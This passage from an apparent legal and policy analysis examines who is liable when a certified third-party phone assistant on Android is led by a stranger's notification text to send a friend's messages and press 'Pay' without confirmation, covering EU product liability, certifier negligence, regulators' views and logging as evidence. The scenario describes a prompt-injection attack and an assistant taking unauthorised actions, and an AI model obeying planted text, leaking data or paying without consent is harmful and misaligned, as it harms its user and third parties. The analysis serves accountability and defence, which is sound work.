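Google could argue that it opened Android because the law required it to. The product liability directive provides a defence when a defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. For the lost photos, Google would have to show that the requirement itself caused the defect. That would be hard if a safer design was available, such as one that kept deleted photos for a month. The Commission required equal access but left the engineering to Google, so the defence should cover only what Google had no choice about.

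Certification, by contrast, could increase Google's exposure to liability. The directive makes a manufacturer liable if a defective component makes its product defective and was connected to it "under the control of the manufacturer". Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so an open interface alone should not make Google answerable for every app that uses it. Approving a named assistant for access to the restricted features is a more deliberate act, and a court might treat it as authorising the connection. The driver would still have to persuade the court that an app she downloaded is a component of Android and that it made Android itself defective, and neither point is obvious.

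The more control Google has over certification, the stronger the case for holding it responsible when a rival's assistant causes harm. Google already approves the certifiers, according to Wolters Kluwer. If it also got the final say that its security staff want, it would find it harder to deny responsibility in court.

An independent certifier could face a negligence claim, as the German testing company TÜV Rheinland did after it approved the quality system of a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections, but must act when evidence suggests that a product may not comply. It left liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. That case arose under the rules for medical devices, so it doesn't settle what an assistant's certifier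 owes to users. By analogy, a certifier that ran reasonable tests in June would have a good defence, but would lose it if it learned of a working attack in August and did nothing. The same reasoning could apply to Google, since it can suspend an assistant and may well be the first to see the attack.

### Too many hands

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by four British regulators, uses the term "many hands problem" for the split of responsibility between the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system around it and the organisation that deploys the system. The paper says that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce anyone's legal responsibility, but warns that consumers may struggle to work out which organisation to contact.

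Some respondents to the regulators' consultation mentioned Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. That passenger had one company to complain to. The driver may hear three explanations, all of which may be partly right: the start-up says the model failed, the model's supplier says the start-up should have filtered the text, and both say Google certified the result.

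The DRCF would have model suppliers build in monitoring, logs and an emergency stop. System suppliers would adapt those tools to the risks of their product, and whoever deploys the system would oversee it. This could prevent harm, but the driver still wouldn't know whom to ask for her money.

Nannini and colleagues propose a long compliance sequence for suppliers, from classifying the system to risk management, security and monitoring after release. It relies on a complete inventory of what the agent can do, which data and systems it accesses, and whose rights it can affect. For each tool, the supplier asks whether it processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes on a platform or works in a regulated sector. The start-up would have found that its payment tool raised questions under financial law and that its message tool affected people who had never installed the assistant.

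They also want the system to authorise each action separately and to give the agent credentials only when it needs them. The proposals are sensible, but a start-up could find the whole sequence expensive, and a phone assistant that can attempt almost anything will never have a complete inventory.

A simpler rule, and one that would help the user more, could require the assistant's supplier to compensate her first and then recover the money from the model's supplier, Google or the certifier according to fault. She chose the supplier and knows its name, and banks already do much the same when a licensed payment company causes an unauthorised payment. Insurance would have to be compulsory, because a start-up with ten employees may not have the money to pay, but suitable cover may be hard to buy. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis which found that traditional insurers are broadly excluding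 AI, while specialists cover only narrow risks.

### Did she tap, or did the agent?

Any of these claims could fail for lack of evidence. Apple warned that actions by an assistant imitating a user would be "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". That is a serious problem for the payment app, which may record only that somebody pressed "Pay". Android could still tell the assistant's presses from the user's, because Computer Control operates apps in a separate window and the system can record which presses came from there.

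For the driver's case, a useful record might contain the following entries.

- 17:42:05: the user asks by voice for help with anything urgent.
- 17:42:09: the assistant reads a notification from an unknown number.
- 17:42:13: the assistant searches her friend's messages.
- 17:42:20: the assistant sends three of them to the unknown number, without confirmation.
- 17:42:31: the assistant presses "Pay" in the separate window, without a fingerprint.

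This would show that she didn't press the button, but it wouldn't prove that the notification caused the payment, although the timing is suspicious. To prove that, an investigator would need everything the model received, including the start-up's hidden instructions and the exact text of the notification. The assistant's own explanation would be weak evidence, just as it was after the deletion of Summer Yue's email.

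An experiment would be more convincing. The investigator could run the same request 100 times with the stranger's text and 100 times without it. If the assistant paid him in 60 of the runs with the text and none of the runs without it, it would be fairly clear that the text was the cause. The test works only if the start-up and its model supplier have kept the version that was running in October. Nannini and colleagues recommend regularly saving snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, so that somebody can later tell random variation from a real change in behaviour. For this test, the snapshots should also identify the model.

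No single party is likely to hold all of this evidence. The start-up has the request and the assistant's orders, the model's supplier may have the full input, Android's log can show where each tap came from, and the payment provider knows whether it checked the customer's identity. Most of these parties could lose money if their own records are complete. Google also competes with the start-up, so an investigator should compare Android's log with the start-up's before trusting either.

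Under the product liability directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. But this helps only with damage the directive covers, which doesn't include the leak or the €25. The AI Act's detailed logging duties apply to high-risk systems, so they don't cover this assistant either. The GDPR gives the driver a right to a copy of her own data, which may include part of the record if the start-up has kept it.

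A full log of an assistant's work would create another danger by recording much of its user's private life. Nannini and colleagues want enough detail to reconstruct an agent's decisions without building a surveillance system. The phone could store the contents in encrypted form and give the supplier only the time and type of each action and a digital fingerprint of each text. The driver could then release the contents if she made a claim, and the fingerprints would show whether anyone had changed them. Google could require such a log in its certification terms, provided that Gemini keeps one too.
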